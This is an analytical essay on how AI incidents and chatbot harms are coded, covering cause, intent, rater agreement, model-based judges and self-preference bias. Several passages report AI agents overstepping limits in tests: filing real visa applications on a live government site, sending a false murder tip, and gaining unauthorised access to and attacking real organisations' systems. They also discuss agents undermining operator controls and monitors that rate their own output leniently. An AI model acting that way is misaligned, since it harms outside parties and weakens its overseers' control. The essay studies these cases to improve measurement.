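Coders who agree that somebody died may still disagree about why. That disagreement can concern three separate questions: what physically or technically caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and who is answerable for it. Codebooks often merge these into one field called "cause" or "failure", even though the answers can involve different parties.

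In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The technical cause was a false alarm, and nobody seems to have intended the result. The school is a strong candidate for responsibility, because no person had to confirm the alarm before armed officers responded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 incidents involving children, codes the case as a reliability failure of the AI system. Its discussion of the case calls the model's error ordinary and attributes the severity to the procedure around it. The study mentions the missing check as a contributing failure, but its statistics include only primary failures, so the totals don't show the procedure's role.

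### Choosing one cause

The MIT tracker's causal categories are entity, intent and timing. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) explains that intent in the underlying scheme means the intent of the chosen entity, so the choice of entity can also determine the intent. Suppose a fraudster clones a chief executive's voice to steal money from a company. The harm is intentional if the coder picks the fraudster as the entity, but presumably unintentional if the coder picks the voice generator.

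Most harms have several causes, so a coder needs a rule for choosing among them. A common rule is to code the "proximal" cause, the one closest to the harm in the chain of events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* follows this rule and records one failure per incident. For example, in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used a "nudification" app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The study codes this as malicious use and doesn't count the app's unrestricted availability, which it treats as a contributing failure.

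The rule makes coding quicker and probably more consistent. But it favours causes near the end of the causal chain, and with generative AI that often means the user. It doesn't identify who could most easily have prevented the harm. The girls in Almendralejo never used the app, and for such cases the study itself recommends restricting what image generators will produce.

Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI and let coders record every failure that contributed to each one. Some incidents involved court filings that contained false information from a chatbot. These were coded both as hallucination, because the system made something up, and as improper use, because the person who filed the document hadn't checked it. Li and colleagues considered both failures necessary for the harm. A coder limited to one cause would have to leave out either the system's failure or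 the person's.

Even with this freedom, coders seldom recorded more than one failure. The published counts total 557 failures for 499 incidents, so if every incident had at least one, at most 58 (12%) had more than one. Most of the incidents may have involved only one failure, but it seems at least as likely that news reports tend to describe one and leave out the rest.

### What "intentional" means when an agent acts

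An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. When an agent causes harm, "intentional" can refer to the user's aim, the developer's aim or the goal the system was pursuing. These can easily differ. A scammer who directs an agent to defraud pensioners intends the harm, but the agent's developer presumably doesn't. A developer might also design a companion chatbot to keep teenagers talking for hours, an aim its users don't share.

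The system's goal is the hardest of these to code. A coder can treat it as the result the agent's actions were directed at, judging by its instructions, written reasoning and actions, without assuming anything like human desire. But an agent can take a step on purpose without aiming at the harm that follows. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog separates harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues a motivation of its own. In cases of harmful compliance, the researchers want to know whether the model recognised the harm before proceeding. In cases of apparent agentic misalignment, they want to know whether it just made an ordinary mistake. A yes-or-no field for intent cannot record these distinctions.

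Recent US federal guidance defines one type of incident by an agent's instructions rather than its intent. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, three agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 that define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the controls its operator had set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the developer. It also excludes cases where the main cause was an adversary directing the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. If coders have access to an agent's instructions, they can usually establish what it was told to do more easily than what it was trying to do.

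### The visa applications

One case from 2026 shows how far the codes can diverge. In an Anthropic test, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

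Under the most-direct-cause rule, the entity is the AI, since the model submitted the forms. A coder who considers earlier causes might choose "human", because people had set up a test in which a model could reach a live government site when the practice form broke. The timing is also uncertain. A test suggests a date before deployment, but companies also test released models, and these applications went to a working public website.

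The code for intent depends on whose aim the coder considers:

| Whose aim | What they were trying to do | Code for intent | What a coder would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user (the staff running the test) | Have the model complete a practice form | Unintentional | The instructions for the task |
| The developer (Anthropic) | Presumably, study the model without involving a real agency | Unintentional | Whether the test was meant to allow access to live sites |
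| The system | Get the form completed and submitted | Intentional as to the submission, unclear as to the consequences | Whether the model recognised that the form was real |

The model evidently submitted the forms on purpose, as a step towards finishing its task, but it may not have been trying to send false applications to a government department. It may have mistaken the live form for another practice copy. "Intentional" would be a much more natural code if the model recognised that the form was real and carried on. The transcript of the test could help to settle this, although a model's written reasoning may leave out something that affected its behaviour.

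Responsibility is easier to code than cause or intent in this case, which is unusual. Anthropic both developed the model and ran the test, so it is responsible whichever role the coder has in mind. If a contractor had built the faulty practice form, the contractor might share the responsibility.

Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident. That seems right if the instruction to use the practice copy counts as a control. It is less obvious that the episode is a harm, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". Under a codebook that requires actual harm, a coder could reasonably exclude the applications.

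### What a news report leaves out

These codes depend on details that a short report may not contain. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) consists of one sentence from the New York Times reporting that Anthropic's agents, "acting on their own", filled out visa applications on the State Department's website. It doesn't mention the practice form, the loading failure, or that the applications were incomplete and unprocessed. A coder with only this sentence would probably choose "AI" and "intentional". The newspaper's full article may well have included the missing facts, but a monitor that collected only the short item wouldn't have them.

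Press accounts also conflict over how many models were involved. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) reports that a single model filed the visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a different model sent the tip. A coder's count of misbehaving systems therefore depends on the article used, and a model coder that reads only one cannot detect the conflict.

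EconoTimes also dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. The dates could matter for responsibility, because Anthropic would look negligent for the August applications if it had noticed the May one and left the test unchanged. EconoTimes suggests that Anthropic hadn't noticed it, since reviewers found the wider pattern later by reading transcripts.

Going to the original source only partly solves the problem. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. It also has the most to lose from an unfavourable account. It volunteered the information, which counts in its favour, but a careful coder would still record that the description of the cause came from the company responsible.

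Earlier security tests led to a similar disagreement over cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The tests presented the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

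The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the damage to the test set-up and rejects the idea that a model decided to break out. Yet the models' actions were the most direct cause. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The attacks were deliberate, but if the model thought the website was a simulated target, harming a real company was not its goal. The Next Web states that the model believed what it was told in the test. The instructions alone can't establish this, because a model might see signs that a target is real and continue anyway.

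### How well people agree

People often disagree about cause, intent and responsibility even when they code the same reports. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coders reached an alpha of 0.67 on the failure behind the harm, compared with 0.73 on the category of harm. Their kappa on worst-case risk was 0.58.

Krippendorff's convention is to draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. Agreement on failures is at the very bottom of that range, so the study treats every finding that depends on them as provisional.

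The coders had most trouble with two distinctions. The first was between violating the norms of a setting (as when a chatbot inside a teenagers' app discusses adult topics) and breaking a rule or regulation. There were 398 incidents in the first category and 227 in the second, together 47% of the total. Because the two are hard to tell apart, the claim that norm violations are the most common failure is less secure than the gap suggests. The second distinction was between improper and malicious use, which depends largely on intent. A reporter may know what somebody did with an AI tool without knowing whether they meant to hurt anyone.

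The broader finding is more reliable because each hard distinction is between two categories in the same family of failures, so confusing them doesn't change the family totals. Failures of deployment, organisation and human use account for 779 incidents, while failures of the model's own behaviour account for 196. The first family includes 146 cases of overreliance or misleadingly human-like design, which a developer might be able to fix. Even if all of these were counted as model failures, the first family would still be larger, with 633 incidents against 342.

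### Coding the worst case

When a report didn't establish whether any harm had occurred, Li and colleagues imagined the worst-case scenario and coded the incident as though that scenario had happened. In one example, a chatbot convinced its user to have their dog put down. The report didn't establish whether this was the wrong decision, so the coders assumed that it was and that the owner had suffered significant harm.

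This gives coders a consistent rule, keeps poorly documented incidents in the data and suits a study meant to identify risks worth preventing. However, it puts harms that occurred and harms that the coders imagined in the same column, so anyone who reads the totals as a count of actual harm will overestimate it. The rule also affects attribution. If the dog was incurably ill, the chatbot may have given reasonable advice, in which case there would be no AI failure to explain.

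The study of children uses a separate flag for incidents where a serious outcome was plausible but unconfirmed, so readers can exclude them. Agreement on this flag was modest, however, so different coders would mark somewhat different cases.

### How an allegation becomes a finding

The AI Incident Database records allegations, and the titles that Paeth and colleagues cite sometimes include "allegedly" or "reportedly". A model that codes incidents can drop this qualification without making an obvious error. Suppose a man claims in a lawsuit that a chatbot's advice cost him his savings, and the company denies it. A newspaper reports both positions, but the model summarizes the article as "chatbot's financial advice led to loss of savings". The coding form lists only human, AI and other as options for the entity, with no option for "disputed", so the model chooses AI. A chart of the results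 then counts the claim as a harm caused by AI, with no indication that the company denied it.

Pipelines with several steps make this more likely. When the model rates severity from a list of harms alone, as in the 2025 version of the MIT tracker, it can't take into account that a harm is only alleged unless the list includes that fact.

Human coders can do the same thing. One worked example in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* is the suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed a long attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. The study cites a New York Times article whose headline is a question about whether the chatbot can be blamed. It records loss of life as the harm and overreliance or misleadingly human-like design as the primary failure. The study clearly states that pairing a harm with a failure indicates a documented association, not a causal mechanism, but in a table the pairing looks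 much like a causal claim.

A codebook can record uncertainty about causes. Paeth and colleagues describe the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which annotators had applied to 188 incidents in the database by 2024. Annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential". They also save the relevant passage from the report and their reasoning, so that others can upgrade or downgrade the code later. The taxonomy covers only technical failures, so it is little help with a deepfake scam in which the software worked as designed.

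### How accurate models are

The MIT pilot tested models directly and found a favourable result on causal categories. However, that result combines entity, intent and timing, and the team didn't choose its ten incidents to include disputes over cause or intent.

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on disputed cases. Suppose one incident in ten has a disputed cause, and a model is right 50% of the time on those and 95% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90.5% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5). About a third of random samples of ten incidents would contain no disputed cases.

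Other results provide only indirect evidence on this question. Xiao and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo identified who had responded to an AI harm 79% of the time, but naming the person who brought a lawsuit is easier than deciding whether the lawsuit is right. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for unauthorised access like that in its security tests. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is evidence that Claude can detect such events, but not that it can judge why they happened.

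Li and colleagues also compare their results with an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, in which language models classified 639 AI incidents of all kinds. The models labelled most harms as not malicious, whereas in Li and colleagues' hand-coded study malicious use was the most common failure, accounting for 198 of the 499 incidents. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI, which is plausible because deepfakes account for much of the malicious use in their data. But the codebooks and the coders also differed, and we can't tell how much each difference contributed unless people and models code the same incidents.

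A better test would use incidents whose cause a court or an official investigation later established. Researchers could give a model only the early news reports and count how often it names the wrong cause and how often it marks the cause as uncertain. They would need to choose incidents resolved after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the model might have learned the outcome in training.

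## Coding harm in chatbot conversations

A coder reading a transcript sees the chatbot's exact words but seldom learns what happened afterward. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his family would be better off without him, and the chatbot replies with tips for sleeping better. The coder can see that the reply ignored a possible sign of suicidal thinking, but usually can't tell whether the man was harmed. "Severe" in a codebook for transcripts therefore usually describes the risk of an injury rather than one known to have occurred.

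The codebook also has to specify which part of the conversation to rate. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots support users in crisis, compared two rules. The first credits a chatbot only for its final reply, while the second credits anything useful it wrote anywhere in the conversation, such as a crisis line number. Switching from the first rule to the second changed 202 of 1,500 yes-or-no judgements, nearly always in the chatbot's favour.

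### The VERA-MH study

Spring Health, a mental health company, developed VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. One language model plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and a model coder rates the conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared the model coder's ratings with clinicians' ratings.

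Coders use the codebook to answer five questions about each conversation: whether the chatbot detected a possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. They rate each question "best practice", "high potential for harm", or a middle rating for replies that are flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone. A fourth rating covers conversations in which the question doesn't arise. The worst fault determines the rating, so good sentences don't make up for a serious omission.

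Clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in openness about it. Three models each played every profile with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), which produced 90 conversations. Six clinicians rated the conversations, three to each, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. Each conversation had five questions, which made 450 items to rate.

The clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77, and all three gave the same rating on 336 of the 450 items. Their majority rating became the consensus label. GPT-4o, the model coder in the main analysis, reached an alpha of 0.81 against the consensus, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

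Comparing 0.81 with 0.77 overstates the model's performance, as the same kind of comparison did in the MIT pilot. Bentley and colleagues also report disagreements between individual raters, which allow a fairer comparison. Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, and GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350. Adding GPT-4o as another rater lowered alpha only from 0.77 to 0.76. On this task, GPT-4o agreed with a clinician about as often as another clinician did, which is a better result than the MIT pilot could establish for severity.

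### What the model coders missed

Recall for "high potential for harm" ranged from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.9% for GPT-5.2. These percentages are consistent with 106 items having that consensus label, in which case the models would have missed between 16 and 24 of them. A company that relied on one of these models to find its chatbot's most dangerous failures would overlook between one in seven and one in four of them.

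The clinicians may have split two to one on some of the missed items, so perfect recall isn't a sensible target. But high overall agreement doesn't guarantee high recall. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha of the four models and the lowest recall, while GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha (0.78) and the highest recall.

Almost all of the serious failures in this study were omissions. GPT-4o gave 98 ratings of "high potential for harm", 45 of them for failing to find out whether the user was suicidal or in danger and 50 for poor guidance towards human help, such as leaving out a crisis line. In the other three cases, the chatbot gave information about possible suicide methods (twice) or diagnosed the user (once). The study is therefore good evidence about whether models detect omissions, but very weak evidence about whether they recognise harmful content.

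In 61 cases, GPT-4o rated an item less dangerous than a clinician who had called it highly dangerous, and in 53 cases it did the reverse. Against the consensus, harsher and more lenient ratings were equally common, at 6.6% each. The full counts don't support Bentley and colleagues' suggestion that the model is usually more cautious than clinicians when they disagree. They based that suggestion on the most common single mismatch, about 46 cases in which GPT-4o chose "high potential for harm" and a clinician chose "best practice".

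Despite that balance, GPT-4o leaned in opposite directions on different questions. It tended to be harsher than the clinicians about guidance to human help (13.3% of ratings harsher, 5.3% more lenient) and more lenient about whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicide (6.6% harsher, 10.5% more lenient). A developer who trusted its ratings would probably overestimate how often the chatbot failed to refer people to human help and underestimate how often it failed to ask about suicide.

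Agreement also varied with the type of conversation. GPT-4o's alpha against the consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed most on the GPT-4o conversations, and practice coding had suggested that long, many-sided replies are harder to rate consistently. Agreement was higher when the simulated user was in imminent danger and open about it. The groups are small, but if the pattern holds, model coders are least reliable when users only hint at what they are thinking.

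### Simulated users and in-house clinicians

Spring Health has released its simulated conversations, the clinicians' ratings and the code, which no company could easily do with real people's suicidal disclosures. But a simulated user may not behave like a real one, or even like the profile it was given. Clinicians' ratings of the user's suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and most of the mismatched ratings were lower than intended. Their ratings of how openly the user disclosed that risk matched only 37% of the time, which is a serious weakness because the indirect users were meant to provide the hardest cases.

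The clinicians found the users' general presentation mostly realistic and their writing somewhat less so, mainly because it was repetitive. None of the ten profiles was of a user under 18, and each conversation stopped at 20 turns or 4,000 words. Nearly a quarter of the clinicians' ratings were "high potential for harm". Replies with that rating would be much rarer in ordinary traffic, which would lower precision even if recall stayed the same.

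Spring Health also tested its own benchmark with its own staff. All of the paper's authors reported working for the company and holding equity in it. The six clinicians were also employees, and one had helped write the user profiles. The clinicians trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. This is good practice, but the resulting alpha of 0.77 measures how well colleagues can learn to apply one rubric. Clinicians from elsewhere might agree less with one another and with the model. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a test with outside clinicians. The ratings are public, so others can at least check the calculations.

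### High agreement, low kappa

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures, but they are much weaker evidence of reliability. GPT-4o-mini plays a therapy client who tries to elicit harmful replies from a counsellor chatbot, then scores the harm from 1 to 5. Two experts read 100 of these dialogues and judged each one harmful or not. When scores of 2 or more were counted as harmful, the model agreed with the first expert on 86.8% of dialogues, with the second on 80.0%, and with their combined judgement on 77.9%. The corresponding kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33, 0.39 and 0.34.

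The published precision and recall make it possible to reconstruct the underlying counts:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues compared | 91 | 90 |
| Expert judged harmful | 82 | 67 |
| Model agreed they were harmful | 75 | 63 |
| Expert judged not harmful | 9 | 23 |
| Model agreed they were not harmful | 4 | 9 |

The first expert considered 82 of 91 dialogues harmful, so a coder who labelled every dialogue harmful would have agreed with that expert 90% of the time, more often than the model did. The same coder would have agreed with the second expert 74% of the time, slightly less than the model's 80%. Kappa is low because the model was poor at recognising harmless dialogues. It labelled as harmful 5 of the 9 dialogues that the first expert considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that the second expert considered harmless.

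Lee and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, and their main results depend on it. They report that between 91% and 99.7% of their attempts to draw out harm succeeded, depending on the chatbot. An attempt counts as a success at a score of 2, which the scoring instructions label "minimal concern". The system revises its approach and tries again, up to five times, until the model coder reports a success. This repetition makes false successes more likely. If a coder wrongly flagged harmless dialogues 20% of the time, and its errors were independent, five tries would produce at least one false success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

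A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, re-coded the chatbots' replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 41% to 62% of them, depending on the chatbot. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences between the chatbots' behaviour. Such differences could explain why agreement varied by chatbot, but not why the two coders so often reached opposite conclusions about the same replies. Both coders are small, older models, and stronger ones might well do better.

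### How the question affects agreement

Clinicians agree much less when the question is broad. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, which ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis, mania or depression. Claude models played the users and rated how concerning each chatbot reply was from 1 to 10. To test these ratings, 27 clinicians provided 488 of their own. The model's ratings correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings of the same item correlated at 0.41.

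Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings are at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. This is right in one sense, but the comparison sets a low standard. At a correlation of 0.49, the model's ratings account for about a quarter of the variation in a clinician's ratings (0.49² ≈ 0.24).

Much of the rest may be noise in the clinicians' ratings. Suppose each clinician's rating is a judgement shared by all clinicians plus individual random variation. If two clinicians correlate at 0.41, even a perfect measure of the shared judgement would correlate with a single clinician at only √0.41 ≈ 0.64. The model's 0.49 would then imply a correlation of about 0.49 / 0.64 ≈ 0.77 with the shared judgement, which suggests that the model ranks replies by concern fairly well. It doesn't show that the model's scores are at the right level, because a model that rated every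 reply two points too high would have the same correlation.

One of the study's own psychiatrists also scored 270 whole conversations, and he agreed with the model much more closely (intraclass correlation 0.73). He had helped design the system, so he probably understood its categories as its designers meant them. Microsoft AI paid for the clinicians' ratings, and one of the authors works there.

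The DistressBench figures look better still, but they measure agreement on whether a chatbot's final reply does specific things that a good reply should do, not on harm or severity. Clinicians approved 6,901 of these items across 718 conversations, and a panel of three models decides by majority vote whether the reply does each one. On 2,908 of these yes-or-no judgements, the panel's agreement with three individual clinicians averaged a kappa of 0.73. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.64, and the panel's agreement with their majority vote was 0.82.

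Rein and colleagues chose this panel because it did best of 455 combinations on the same conversations, but that made little difference. When they repeated the selection on some conversations and tested it on others, kappa was still about 0.72. It depended much more on the kind of criterion:

| What the criterion asks about the reply | Kappa among clinicians | Kappa, panel with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
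| Gives the right crisis resources | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Offers steps to calm the crisis | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Contains no harmful suggestions | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Recognises the user's distress | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Kappa is highest for whether the reply contains something identifiable, such as a telephone number. It is much lower for harmful suggestions, the category closest to harm coding. Part of this gap arises because about 85% of replies met this criterion, and kappa tends to be lower when most items receive the same rating. Even so, the pooled kappa of 0.73 is a misleading measure of how well the panel detects harmful content.

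Rein and colleagues also asked the same clinicians a broader question, whether each of the chatbot's turns was safe, ambiguous or unsafe. Kappa fell to about 0.03, barely above chance, and the researchers withdrew the results. If trained clinicians can't agree on which turns are unsafe, nobody can validate a model's answers by comparing them with theirs. Breaking "unsafe" into specific criteria makes agreement possible, but it may leave out part of what people mean by the word. Replies that clinicians would have been willing to send met only slightly more of the criteria on average (67%) than replies they wouldn't have sent (58%).

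Narrow questions can help models too. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of safety rules and asked it which ones a chatbot's reply had broken. The model marked 55 of the 65 replies that contained a crisis resource as lacking one. When the researchers asked it only whether a recognised resource was present, it answered yes for 54 of those 55. It could detect the resource but misapplied the rule about it. Current models are well ahead of Llama 3.3 and may make this mistake less often, but asking for the facts and applying the rule separately would make such a mistake easier to find.

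### Claude's coding of Claude conversations

All of these tests used small collections of text that researchers had chosen or simulated. Companies that run chatbots have enormous numbers of real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to code 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain were from Anthropic, which also provided most of the resources, though two of the four authors have outside affiliations.

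The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment. They consider a person disempowered if the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the main codes record only a conversation's potential to have these effects. A chatbot that doesn't correct a mistaken statistic might be a mild case of potential to distort beliefs, while one that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot might be a severe case.

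The coding used a method called Clio, which Anthropic developed to study conversations without having staff read them. It had four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, along with those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered the kinds of disempowerment potential, and four covered circumstances that might make it worse, such as the user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to the chatbot. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the effect had actually occurred.
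3. Opus wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster with illustrative quotations that weren't anyone's exact words.

The rates were low, but they varied a good deal by subject:

| Code | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
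| Severe user vulnerability | about 1 in 300 |
| Signs that beliefs had been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions against the user's values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | under 1% |

The signs of actual distortion are the closest the study comes to recording consequences. They include users who acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and users who sent a message Claude had drafted and later wrote that it "wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as likely lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but it depends on nearly all of the cases Claude flagged being real. Because such cases are so rare, even a tiny rate of false positives could add more cases than Claude missed.

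The clusters show what the severe cases look like, for example long exchanges in which Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". They are less suitable for estimating how common each mechanism was, because those estimates rely on Opus's coding of the cluster summaries, which were themselves summaries of Opus's descriptions. An error at any of these steps would carry through to the next, and the validation appendix covers only the screening and the ratings.

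### What "within one level" can hide

The paper's main text reports that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one severity level of the human label. This is an easy test on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). A coder who always answers "mild" is within one level of every label except "severe", and so would score 90% if 10% of the labels were severe.

Suppose that 60% of the labels are "none", 15% "mild", 15% "moderate" and 10% "severe":

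| Coder's answer, every time | Exact match | Within one level | Severe cases found | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 75% | 0% | 0 |
| Mild | 15% | 90% | 0% | 0 |

The test also doesn't penalize the errors that matter most for the study's results. A coder who rated every moderate case as severe would still score 100% on those cases, but the reported number of severe conversations might be several times too high.

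According to the appendix, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which makes 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched 260 of these exactly (74.3%), missed 77 by one level and missed 13 by two or three, so 96.3% of its ratings were within one level of the person's. Sonnet 4.5 had slightly more exact matches (75.7%) but fewer ratings within one level (90.3%). The researchers chose Opus because more of its ratings were within one level. This was reasonable, since large errors are worse than small ones, but choosing by exact matches would have favoured Sonnet.

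Opus probably did much better than a coder who always answers "mild". The researchers had included extra conversations that an earlier version of the coder had rated severe. If each of the 50 conversations were severe on just one of the seven scales, 14% of the labels would be severe, and always answering "mild" would score 86%. But the appendix doesn't report the mix of labels, kappa, or recall for severe cases, so we can't tell how many of the severe conversations Opus found. Even with those figures, 50 conversations would allow only a rough estimate, especially for a single scale.

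There was no second labeller, so the study has no human baseline. Lyu and colleagues provide a rough comparison, though they used a different severity scale. Their two clinicians, both doctoral trainees, gave the same rating on 59 of 94 messages (63%) and came within one level on 89 (95%), with a weighted kappa of 0.68. Claude's figures are therefore in the range one might expect from a second person, although the clinicians still disagreed on more than a third of the messages.

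The choice of labeller also matters. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) coded whether chatbot replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit endorsed the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame. This is close to what Anthropic was trying to detect. Untrained raters, voting by majority, noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Two model coders agreed substantially with the trained raters. If a model is checked against a single human labeller, a disagreement could easily be the person's mistake rather than the model's, and an error that both made would be counted as a correct classification.

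The test of the screening step compared the small model, Haiku, with the larger Opus, without using human labels. Among 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. This comparison would not reveal any kind of harmful conversation that both models miss.

### What companies can see and outsiders cannot

Both validation samples came from conversations in which users had given Claude a thumbs up or thumbs down. The paper states that nobody viewed user data without permission, which is presumably why the researchers used feedback data for the human check. The feedback conversations were not representative of the ordinary ones that produced the headline rates. Haiku kept about 22% of the feedback conversations as potentially relevant, compared with 7% of the ordinary ones.

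Private coding still has advantages. It can detect something that happens once in 1,300 conversations, which a set of 90 simulated conversations would almost certainly miss. It also reflects what users actually write, including people who would never talk to a researcher or a newspaper, and it exposes fewer intimate conversations to human readers than a manual study of the same size would. Anthropic published the classification prompts and some findings unfavorable to the company, including that users gave higher approval to conversations with more disempowerment potential.

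But the company chose the categories, supplied the coder, owned the chatbot and held the only copy of the data. Claude models were coding conversations with Claude models, so any bias towards a model's own output could also have lowered the rates. Outsiders can test the coder by running the published prompts on conversations that users have donated or made public, and comparing the results with those of independent clinicians. They can't verify the 0.076% figure this way, because nobody outside the company can draw and code another sample from the same week.

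Estimates from different companies aren't much use for checking one another. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent while using ChatGPT, and Bentley and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of the scale of the problem. It is about 0.15% of the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues mention. Anthropic's figure of one in 300 for severe vulnerability looks about twice as high, but it is a share of conversations instead of people, and it covers acute crises of any kind. Someone who has 20 conversations in a week has 20 chances to enter OpenAI's count but can enter it only once, whereas Anthropic counts each conversation separately. The two companies could therefore publish very different percentages even if their users were equally distressed and their coders equally accurate.

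## How models rate their own output

Anthropic's rates of harm depend partly on whether Claude rates its own writing leniently. Researchers have mostly looked for such leniency in other tasks, such as picking the better of two answers. They call the model that does the rating a judge. Some study self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from another source. Others study self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

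### Why a preference may be justified

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written. They also found that models better at recognising their own news summaries tended to prefer them more strongly. The result worried safety researchers because developers increasingly use models to grade, filter and monitor the output of other models, including copies of the same model.

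A model that prefers its own answers may be right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight anonymised answers to each question. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers. Across all eight judges, its answers came first 69% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the next best model, so most of its preference for its own answers was evidently correct.

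The usual fix is to look only at questions where the judge's own answer was wrong and a competitor's was right, so that any vote for its own answer is a mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that these questions were probably hard for the judge, so it may also be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones on them. It could vote for its own wrong answer half the time just by guessing.

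### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control, which works as follows:

1. Find a question that the judge answered wrongly and a competitor answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find another model that also answered the question wrongly.
4. Show the judge that model's wrong answer alongside the competitor's correct one, and record the probability that it votes for the wrong one.
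5. Subtract the probability in step 4 from the probability in step 2, and average the result over all such questions.

In symbols, the difference for a question x is

Δ(x) = s(x, own, correct) − s(x, other, correct)

where s(x, A, B) is the probability that the judge votes for answer A over answer B. In step 4 the judge has no answer of its own to favour, so s(x, other, correct) measures how easily a wrong answer fools it. Self-preference is whatever the judge adds for its own wrong answer.

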